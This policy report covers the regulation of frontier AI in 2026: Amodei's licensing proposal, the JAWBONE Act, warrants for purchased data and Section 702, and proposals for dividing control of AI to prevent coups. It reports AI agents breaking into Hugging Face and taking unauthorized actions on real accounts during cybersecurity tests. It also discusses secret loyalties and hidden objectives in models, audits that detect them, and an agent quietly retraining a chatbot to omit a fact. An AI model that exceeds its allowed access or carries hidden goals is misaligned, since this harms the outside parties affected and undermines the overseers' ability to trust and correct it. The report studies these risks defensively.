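In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that Congress replace voluntary promises with law. The law would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

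He argues that the danger of AI depends on how its developers behave, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Competition discourages them from doing so. In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that abilities were advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. The waiting period before a model helps design its successor fits this concern, because without it a hidden flaw may spread to the successor before anyone finds it. The delay would also give auditors time to look for a secret loyalty.

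*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, usually to keep out competitors. If the new rules cost each company $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 40 percent for a startup with $50 million. However, Amodei's rules would apply to frontier companies, and any startup that reached the frontier would already be spending much more than $20 million on computing. The waiting period would hurt whichever company was ahead, which might well be Anthropic.

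Sacks's point about discretion is stronger. If officials can block training, every company has a reason to please them, and a well-connected company could ask them to delay a rival's approval. An administration could also use the power against a company it disliked. Anthropic has more experience of this danger than most companies, so its willingness to give the government more power over itself is some evidence that Amodei's fears are sincere, though he may expect a friendlier administration by the time the rules apply.

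Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Liability gives officials less to bargain with, because courts decide after a harm has occurred and anyone injured can sue. It works badly for harms larger than a company could pay for. It also does little about a secret loyalty, because by the time anyone is injured, it is too late to sue.

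Other companies' views are mixed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, but VandeHei and Allen report that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. When the largest companies in an industry ask for regulation together, the reason could be fear or a wish for protection from newcomers. The details of a law would be better evidence of which, because a published standard and a right of appeal would protect a small rival in a way that a private understanding with a task force would not.

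### Checks that still work

Anthropic's lawsuits show that a company can fight the federal government in public and win at least in part, but not that every company would. Officials can favor some companies while they punish another, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government acted against Anthropic. Joint capture would not have to include every laboratory. An excluded company would have a strong motive to expose the others, so it would probably be a better check than any company inside the arrangement.

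State governments can act against AI companies when the federal government does not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state has not yet proved its case, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce internal documents even if the federal government would rather it didn't. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on innovation and security calls an inconsistent and costly set of state laws. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override many of them.

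Elections are a slower check. When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, their committees will be able to demand documents and testimony about the accord and the cryptography briefing. But they can't run the agencies, and the president can veto their bills. The new majority may also need the companies' help. Still, the government remains accountable to voters, who can take Congress away from the president's party in a single election.

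Foreign governments are harder for the US government to influence. The European Commission can fine X even if the president favors Grok, and Chinese laboratories release open-weight models that American officials cannot withdraw. These limits check American power, but they do less to protect people who live under the other governments.

### Companies without a partner

Schneier and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in July 2026 that corporate power alone is the larger danger. Good evidence supports their view. Musk changed Grok's politics without any official's help, and the White House Accord leaves the companies to police themselves. A company can also withhold a model, raise its price or alter its answers without the hearings and published reasons that a government often owes people.

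The dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of the government's power over AI companies, since the government's announcements quickly alarmed many of the company's customers. Unlike companies, governments can also arrest people. For now, the companies seem to have more control over what AI systems do, even though the government has more power to frighten the people who make them.

People who fear companies most will want a stronger regulator. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours cautions that closer government oversight, while it could stop a company from seizing power, could make it easier for officials to do so.

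The choice of regulator can reduce or increase that risk. Clayton, who leads the AI task force, also oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Emil Michael, one of his deputies on the task force, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Both men are supervising companies whose products their own agencies want to use.

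## Which laws would limit secret pressure and data buying by officials?

Federal officials who secretly pressure a platform over speech risk little, since the people affected seldom find out and rarely win in court when they do. The JAWBONE Act, which a Senate committee approved in September 2026, would let those people sue for damages. It would also make agencies publish summaries of their contacts with platforms and AI companies. Congress has separately considered requiring warrants for data that agencies buy and for searches of Americans' messages under Section 702. Proposals to restrict supply chain designations and AI surveillance are much less developed.

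### What the JAWBONE Act would forbid

U.S. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (S. 4749) in June 2026. In its original form, the bill would forbid federal agencies and their employees from coercing, or trying to coerce, a broadcaster, an online service or an AI provider into changing what it carries.

Coercion would mean taking a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", threatening one, or implying that one is possible. Judges would consider eight factors. Three (tone, regulatory power and any mention of consequences) come from a test that several appeals courts already use. The other five are whether the message was private, whether it disclaimed legal force, whether it offered useful facts, whether it was meant to help the company obey existing law, and whether it led the company to act against its own policies. The list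 omits the test's fourth factor, whether the company felt threatened.

The bill covers pressure to remove a post and pressure to change a platform's ranking system or moderation policy, which *Murthy* makes hard to challenge. For AI companies, it covers pressure to add, alter or remove information that a model generates, which would probably include pressure to add a line to a system prompt. But it applies only to expression that the First Amendment protects, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers qualify. If they don't, the bill would do little for chatbot users.

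Officials could avoid liability by proving that they were acting under a warrant, investigating a company or enforcing the law against it without violating the First Amendment, or giving instructions about their own agency's use of a service. The last exception would still let the Pentagon tell a supplier how a military chatbot should answer.

The bill would not have covered some of the best-known cases of pressure. It does not apply to state officials, such as the New York regulator in *Vullo* or the Missouri attorney general who wrote to AI companies about their rankings of presidents. It does not protect insurers or banks. It also does not mention the president, and courts are reluctant to apply general terms to him. The bill would probably not cover an official who offered a company a new contract in return for a friendlier chatbot, because she would not be threatening anything.

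### Who could sue, and for what

Anyone harmed by a violation could sue the agency or the employee, and a state attorney general could sue on behalf of residents. A successful plaintiff could collect compensation and legal fees, but not punitive damages. The judge could also order the officials to stop.

The right to damages would be a large change. A federal statute lets people sue state officials, such as Vullo, for violating the Constitution, but no similar statute covers federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to create a damages claim against federal officials for retaliating against speech.

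The bill would narrow officials' immunity without abolishing it. An official could no longer escape liability by saying she had believed the speech was unprotected, but she could presumably still argue that the law was unclear. The Justice Department would defend any employee who asked, and the government would pay any award. An employee who acted in a "willful and wanton manner" would lose that protection and have to repay the cost of her defense.

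Under the bill, plaintiffs could also get evidence sooner. A judge can normally dismiss a suit before the plaintiff has seen any government records, which is a serious obstacle when the best evidence is a private email. The bill would let a plaintiff ask for 30 days to gather the evidence she needs to oppose dismissal, and the judge could add up to 30 more.

### A public log of official contacts

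Agencies would have to report at least every 120 days on their messages to covered companies about the speech those companies carry or their rules for it, including phone calls and polite requests. The White House science office would publish a searchable summary of each contact on a website, including anything the official asked for, even by implication. The leaders of two congressional committees would get the full records. A company could file a complaint through the website, and the office would have 15 days to send it to Congress and the agency's inspector general.

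This log would record many informal requests that transparency reports miss, but it would leave out classified information, contacts about child sexual abuse material and anything covered by the three exceptions. It would also depend partly on employees reporting themselves, and an official who has just made a threat by phone has an obvious reason not to report it. Inspectors general would audit each agency every two years, but the Cato Institute wants a clear punishment for officials who fail to report. The institute would also let the public read the full messages, which would be safer than relying on summaries written by the president's staff.

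The log would probably not include the government's consultations with Anthropic and OpenAI about weaknesses in encryption, because they concerned what the companies would announce rather than what their models would say. Much of the discussion may also be classified.

### A phone call about a heart drug

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells people who ask about a heart drug that two studies have linked it to liver damage. An official at the Food and Drug Administration phones the company and calls the answer alarmist. He mentions that his agency is considering whether to regulate the chatbot as a medical device. The company changes the system prompt, and the chatbot stops mentioning the studies. A patient who takes the drug sees the old answer in March and the new one in May.

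| | Without the bill | With the bill |
|---|---|---|
| What she could discover | That the answer changed, and possibly why, if someone talks or a public records request turns up an email | Also a summary of the call, months later, if the agency reported it |
| What she would have to prove | That unlawful pressure caused the change, that the change injured her, and that a court order would help | Coercion, and an injury that it caused; the government would have to prove any exception |
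| What she could recover | At most, an order against the official or agency | Compensation, legal fees and an order |

She would have good evidence of coercion if she learned what the official had said. He spoke privately, worked for an agency with power over medical devices, hinted at consequences and gave no disclaimer. The government might reply that he was enforcing the law on medical devices, but it would have to prove that.

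The patient's main difficulty would still be standing. Cruz said the bill would give standing to people who believe the government harmed their speech, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). But Congress can't waive the constitutional requirement of a concrete injury, and *Murthy* makes it hard to sue as a listener. She would have a much better case if she had kept taking the drug and damaged her liver than if she had only read a less useful answer. The researchers who wrote the two studies might also have a better claim, since the chatbot had stopped mentioning their work.

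Even if she won, she might collect very little, because the bill sets no minimum award and most people could not put a dollar amount on the harm from a bland answer. An award of legal fees might matter more, because it would give a lawyer a reason to take the case. As in *Rosado*, the judge could forbid further threats but could not make the company restore anything.

The company would have the simplest claim, because the official threatened it directly, but a company that has given in is unlikely to sue.

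### Supporters and critics

The bill's supporters range from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Tax Reform, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*. They argue that private pressure is hard to uncover and that courts dismiss cases once the officials responsible have left office. Among the bill's sponsors, Wyden mainly cites President Trump's threats against cable companies over late-night shows, while Cruz accuses CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, of pressing platforms to silence critics of vaccine mandates and people who alleged election fraud.

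Cruz uses CISA as an example, but his bill would probably let the agency keep sending messages to platforms, because its usual disclaimer that it would take no action would count against a finding of coercion. CISA would have to report those messages.

The Commerce Committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on September 16, 2026, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. It also adopted changes by Cruz that limit the law-enforcement exception to federal law, so a federal agent who helps state police with a fraud case might be unable to rely on it.

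Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove the contact log and the references to communications with AI providers. It would also have required a judge to find that any consent decree under the bill was in the public interest, which might have discouraged friendly settlements like the one that ended the *Murthy* litigation. The amendment failed by 15 votes to 13.

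Cantwell worried that an Energy Department employee might be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She argued that no federal law covers such a request, so the employee could not use the law-enforcement exception. Her example is weakened by the fact that a request is coercion only if the employee at least implies a penalty. But an employee who isn't sure how a court would read his words may decide not to call, since he would gain nothing personally from giving the warning. Cruz promised to work with Cantwell on how the bill applies to AI.

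The log could also help criminals. A fraudster who read that an agency had asked Facebook about fake investment advertisements might guess that investigators were close. The bill leaves lawful investigations out of the log and allows redactions, but Cato warns that officials could use broad exceptions to keep pressing companies by describing the pressure as exempt. Cato also warns that early access to evidence could burden the government with speculative lawsuits.

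Officials could also apply pressure in other ways. A state attorney general could make the phone call, or a federal official could quietly encourage a foreign regulator to demand the change. The bill does not restrict foreign governments, and their demands could change the model for Americans too.

The COLLUDE Act, proposed by Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, would instead penalize platforms. A platform would lose its Section 230 protection if it made content decisions based on government communications, with exceptions for legitimate law enforcement and national security. For example, a platform might lose its protection if it deleted a post with the wrong vaccine dosage after a CDC warning. In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports the JAWBONE Act, said Schmitt's bill would chill speech. The committee was due to consider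 it on November 18.

The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the JAWBONE Act. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Cantwell is in line to chair the committee in the next Congress, which makes changes to the AI provisions more likely.

### Warrants for purchased data

The JAWBONE Act would not stop an agency from buying phone locations, because buying them involves no threat to the broker. The best-known proposal on purchases is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Wyden first introduced in 2021. It would bar police and intelligence agencies from buying certain records, including location data, that they would need a court order to demand from a phone or internet company. Prosecutors could not use records bought in violation of the act as evidence.

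The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In November 2026, more than 25 civil society groups were still asking Congress to close the "data broker loophole", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill, partly because foreign governments and private companies could still have bought the same data. That is a good reason to regulate brokers as well, but a weaker one for exempting the FBI, which can arrest people based on what it buys.

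The bill would make agencies go to court for data they can now buy. It also covers data obtained by deceiving users, so it would probably apply to chatbot conversations secretly copied by a browser extension. But it protects only Americans and people in the United States. It may also be unclear whether an agency breaks the law if it pays a company to analyze the records and report only the conclusions, such as which phones were at a protest.

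### A warrant to search Section 702 data

In April 2024, the House rejected, on a 212–212 tie, an amendment that would have required the FBI to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages. Congress instead wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law.

The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall from about 327 a day to about 20. Judges could now review the requests much more easily. Opponents of a warrant can reply that the fall shows internal controls are working. They also point out that agents run some searches to find victims of foreign hackers, and would have no probable cause to suspect those victims of anything. The 2024 amendment partly addressed this with exceptions for emergencies, consent and some cybersecurity searches.

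*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress begins. Wyden opposes renewing it without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to achieving them. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill. Reformers have some leverage because the agencies' current orders expire in March 2027.

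A warrant requirement might not cover searches by AI. The existing rules concern search terms likely to identify an American, such as a name or email address. An agent could ask a model to find everyone discussing a protest without entering anyone's name. Congress could cover such searches by requiring a warrant before an agent reads an American's messages, however the software found them.

### Narrower supply chain powers

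According to Quartz (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic that Congress had designed to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk. The trade group CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the September ruling against Anthropic widened the definition of a supply chain risk and left contractors more uncertain.

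Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed barring federal agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. A House committee rejected the idea, according to *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One objection was that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI and should not settle the matter in an amendment. Liccardo's proposal would help a company in Anthropic's position, but not a company punished for other reasons, such as criticizing the president.

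Congress could protect more companies by narrowing the definition of a supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the words "otherwise manipulate" in that definition. If Congress limited those words to covert or hostile acts, a supplier that openly stated its limits in a contract would not count as a risk. The Pentagon could still stop buying from that supplier, but it could not use the 2018 law to keep the product out of its contractors' work. The annual defense bill would be a natural place for the change, since Field (2026) lists supply chain risk frameworks among the reforms that lawmakers are advancing this year.

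A better definition would not stop officials from making threats they have no power to carry out, such as Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic.

### Surveillance limits in law instead of contracts

OpenAI could agree to drop the clause on domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract, and the clause would not apply if the Pentagon switched to another company's model. A statute could cover every supplier and open-weight models that an agency runs itself. It would also address the objection that a private company should not decide what the military may do.

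A statute that banned only "domestic surveillance" could fail to cover searches of Section 702 data, as could a contract with the same wording. A clearer rule would require a warrant before an agency used AI to compile a file on an American from bulk data, however it obtained the data. Agencies would probably want an exception for emergencies, such as finding the American contacts of someone planning an attack.

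The rule would be hard to enforce. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. People would face the same problem if an agency secretly used AI to study them. The company that supplied the AI may not know either. Anthropic, for example, could not see how the military used Claude. Congress could require agencies to record what officials ask AI models to do and let inspectors general and congressional committees audit those records.

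## How could control of frontier AI be divided?

Laws against secret pressure help only if somebody learns of the pressure and can safely report it. Most proposals for dividing control of frontier AI therefore try to ensure that a president or chief executive can't change or misuse a powerful model without help from people who might refuse or report it. AI companies have adopted weak forms of some of these proposals, but a determined chief executive could probably get around them. Outside checks are harder for one person to remove, though some would also make dangerous abilities easier to misuse.

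### Inside the companies

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists model specifications among its countermeasures. A model specification is a document that sets out how a model should behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. It could require the model to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass the company's security or build a secret loyalty into another model. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their specifications, so outsiders can complain when a model breaks the rules. But outsiders can't see any rules that a company trains into a model without publishing them.

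Forethought also proposes dividing the work of building a model. Separate teams would write the specification, turn it into training data and train the model, and more than one person would review all the code. The company would then compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short string that changes if anyone alters the parameters, and store it in several places. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering but not a secret loyalty added during training.

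Suppose each of three reviewers would approve an improper change one time in five. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve it is

0.2³ = 0.008,

or less than 1 percent. If all three simply follow the same boss, the chance is still 20 percent. After an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler after more changes to its instructions, which the reviewers had either missed or approved. Anthropic has required two people to authorize access to its model weights since 2025, but that rule mainly protects against theft.

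Companies could also keep records of how their own staff use AI. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat, because they can demand access to versions of a model that refuse nothing. A single request may look innocent, since an engineer has to find a security flaw whether she wants to fix it or exploit it. A reviewer who sees a month of requests has a better chance of noticing a plot. But a court could order the company to hand over the records, so its lawyers may prefer not to keep them. Reviewing records later also does little to protect against a military system that can do great harm after one bad order.

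An audit for secret loyalties looks for hidden objectives in the model itself. In a 2025 experiment that Forethought cites, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked several teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. The teams that could examine the training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to see the training data, the code and its change history. Anthropic has published its own checks for hidden goals since May 2025, but no company appears to have promised outsiders all of that access.

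Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers these audits useful but narrow. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she warned that they could shift the danger from one group to another instead of reducing it. For example, an audit might stop a chief executive from building a secret loyalty into military AI, but it would not stop a president from openly ordering the same system to obey him alone.

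### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees can report what records and audits miss, if they can do so without losing their jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

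OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it has not said publicly what the researchers did. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also gives the researchers' account. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

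Both accounts could be partly true, because a rule about sensitive information can cover information an evaluator needs. OpenAI has good reason to protect some of it, such as security details that would help hackers. But outsiders can't judge whether the researchers were careless without more evidence from the company. The three also worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly, which could happen even if the dismissals were justified.

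The problem dates back to at least 2024, when OpenAI fired two other safety researchers over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported. That year, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

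California has gone furthest among American states in protecting such employees. A state law in force since January 2026 bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, so it might not have helped the three researchers even if their account is right. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in late October to protect whistleblowers. A company could provide much of the missing protection itself by agreeing in writing what its staff may tell an evaluator, and by letting someone outside management review any dismissal over such disclosures.

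### Inside government

An army that buys all its AI from one company would be vulnerable if the models had a secret loyalty or a shared security flaw. Forethought recommends using several independent suppliers. Each supplier would also need to design its products with a different developer's AI, because three drone makers that write their software with the same model could all end up with the same hidden flaw. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Having several suppliers limits any one company's power over the government, but it can also make it easier for the government to replace a company that objects to an order, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

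Forethought would also divide control of autonomous weapons among many officers. Each could command a small group of weapons, or orders to large groups could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Such approvals would make a coup harder but could delay a response to an attack. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment.

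Legislatures and courts could check the executive better if they had AI as good as the executive's. Hadshar would also give investigative journalists access. A congressional committee could use a model to test an agency's economic forecast, and an inspector general could use one to search the agency's records for unlawful orders. These checks would fail if everyone relied on a model with the same bias. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. The president's June 2026 order encourages companies to give the government access to unreleased models, but there is no public sign that Congress or the courts regularly get such access.

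### AI that refuses unlawful orders

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could replace many of the officials who might refuse an illegal order. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents in sensitive government jobs should refuse such orders too. These agents would otherwise serve their superiors loyally, but would not break the law to carry out a lawful order. Agencies would test every agent and deploy only those that met a minimum score.

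The proposal for law-following AI uses a hypothetical case to show why lawsuits are not enough. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person and the state may be immune. According to Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, the proposal's main innovation is to give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

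For an AI agent to refuse an unlawful order, the agent or someone else must first decide what the law means. If the agent relied on its own reading, it might reach a radical conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which would leave the interpretation of the law to judges. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, since none of these makes an act legal.

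However, some rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind executive agencies, usually through Justice Department lawyers. If AI agents had to accept those interpretations, a president could get around the safeguard by having a lawyer declare an order legal. But a law requiring agents that can reject them might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and his colleagues leave open whether agents should have to accept the interpretations.

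Judges could also gain too much power. If one trial judge could change the behavior of every government agent in the country, people would have a strong motive to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

Leaving contested questions to courts seems the best of these options, because a president can't replace judges as easily as legal advisers. It would probably work best against flagrant abuses, such as an order to arrest the legislature. It would do much less to stop surveillance that may be legal, such as compiling files on protesters from purchased phone records.

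Strict obedience can also cause problems. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that automatic compliance could give rarely enforced rules an effect that legislators never intended. An agent might also learn that men commit more violent crime and refuse a man's request that it would have granted if a woman had made it. Some AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, but no government appears to require the tests that O'Keefe and colleagues want.

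### Outside both

Independent evaluators can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not publicize. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed in August 2026 that agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unauthorized actions involving real outside accounts during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an evaluator that works for OpenAI, found a separate incident. A company that chooses and pays its evaluators can stop hiring the ones it dislikes, and the auditors promised in the White House Accord will report to the companies' own boards. A government that appoints the evaluators could abuse that power too. One reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, suggested that leaders might use the fear of a coup to justify installing their allies as supervisors of AI laboratories.

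Open weights give the public a more permanent check. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep that version indefinitely, and no official can secretly change it. But the developer can't recall a dangerous model, and users can modify it so that it no longer refuses requests.

Suppose each organization with access to a dangerous ability has a 1 percent chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. With five such organizations, the chance that at least one misuses it is

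1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent. With a hundred organizations it is about 63 percent. A single holder would misuse it only 1 percent of the time, but nobody else would have a comparable ability with which to resist. Each new holder is also another target for thieves.

The right amount of sharing therefore depends on the ability being shared. Forethought favors wide access to AI that gives strategic advice, because it is mostly useful and a monopoly on it would be dangerous. It would give hacking abilities to people who protect critical systems before everyone else, so that they could fix flaws first. It would keep weapons design secret but have several government bodies supervise it. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also supports broad sharing but cautions that it has its own risks. These distinctions are sensible but hard to apply to a general-purpose model, since a single download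 may contain all of these abilities.

A publicly owned model would give people an alternative to American and Chinese companies. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released one, Apertus, in September 2025, with open weights and documented training data, but it is much weaker than the frontier models. California's 2025 AI law calls for a plan for a public computing cluster. A public model could concentrate control further if ministers controlled its answers, so it would need some of the independence that democracies give public broadcasters.

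Users could also choose their own filters. Bluesky, a social network, lets users pick who ranks and labels the posts they see, and EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not use personal profiling. A chatbot provider could let users choose among filters made by others. Most people would probably keep the default, though, and a filter cannot restore facts that the model leaves out.

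Portable data makes it easier to leave a company that misuses its control. ChatGPT users can already download their conversations, and EU law gives people a general right to take their data elsewhere. A rival would be a more realistic alternative if it could import a person's whole history, but a file containing that history would also be useful to a thief or the police.

Some people want to combine frontier AI development in one national or international project, which could reduce racing between companies and better protect models from theft. Forethought warns that this would leave the government and the military dependent on a single supplier, and that outsiders could find it very hard to check that supplier's models for secret loyalties. Hadshar prefers something like Intelsat, the organization that countries set up in the 1960s to share communications satellites. An international body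 that no country controlled alone would give contracts to several competing AI developers. No such body exists for frontier AI, and the largest AI powers would have to agree to join it.

### One secret request

Suppose federal auditors find that disaster aid went mostly to counties that voted for the president. A White House aide phones the head of a company whose chatbot has 300 million users and asks her to make the chatbot stop mentioning the finding. He adds that the government has not yet approved her company's merger, and she agrees.

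| Stage | Who could notice or stop the change | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The call | The chief executive, or readers of the contact log if the JAWBONE Act passed | She gives in, and the aide doesn't report the call |
| Her instructions to staff | Engineers who refuse or report it | She tells them that the finding is unreliable |
| Internal approval | Reviewers on separate teams | They all answer to her |
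| Tests before release | Outside evaluators who compare the new version with the old one | They test for hacking and weapons, not for missing news |
| Release | Readers of the published system prompt | The company retrains the model instead |
| Everyday use | Users who put the same question to a rival or open-weight model | The rivals got the same call, or the open model is too old to know about the audit |
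| Later investigation | Congress, a court or an inspector general | The company kept no record of who asked for the change |

If the company published its prompts, a line about the audit might cause a scandal within hours, so the chief executive would probably have the model retrained instead, which would be slower and involve more people. An engineer who wanted to expose the change would have little protection under California's AI law, because a missing fact about disaster aid is not a catastrophic danger. Today the change would be most likely to come to light if a journalist noticed that other companies' chatbots still mentioned the audit.

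If AI agents did the retraining, the chief executive might not need an engineer. Even an agent that follows the law might do as she asked, because the company is generally free to decide what its chatbot leaves out. The aide's threat would probably be illegal, but the agent might never learn about the call.

Two fairly cheap measures would make the secret harder to keep. An outside evaluator could ask every new version of the model the same politically awkward questions and publish any large changes in the answers. The company could also record who requested each change to the model and why, and keep a copy with someone it can't fire. The chief executive could still lie in that record, but a court or a congressional committee might later find the lie.
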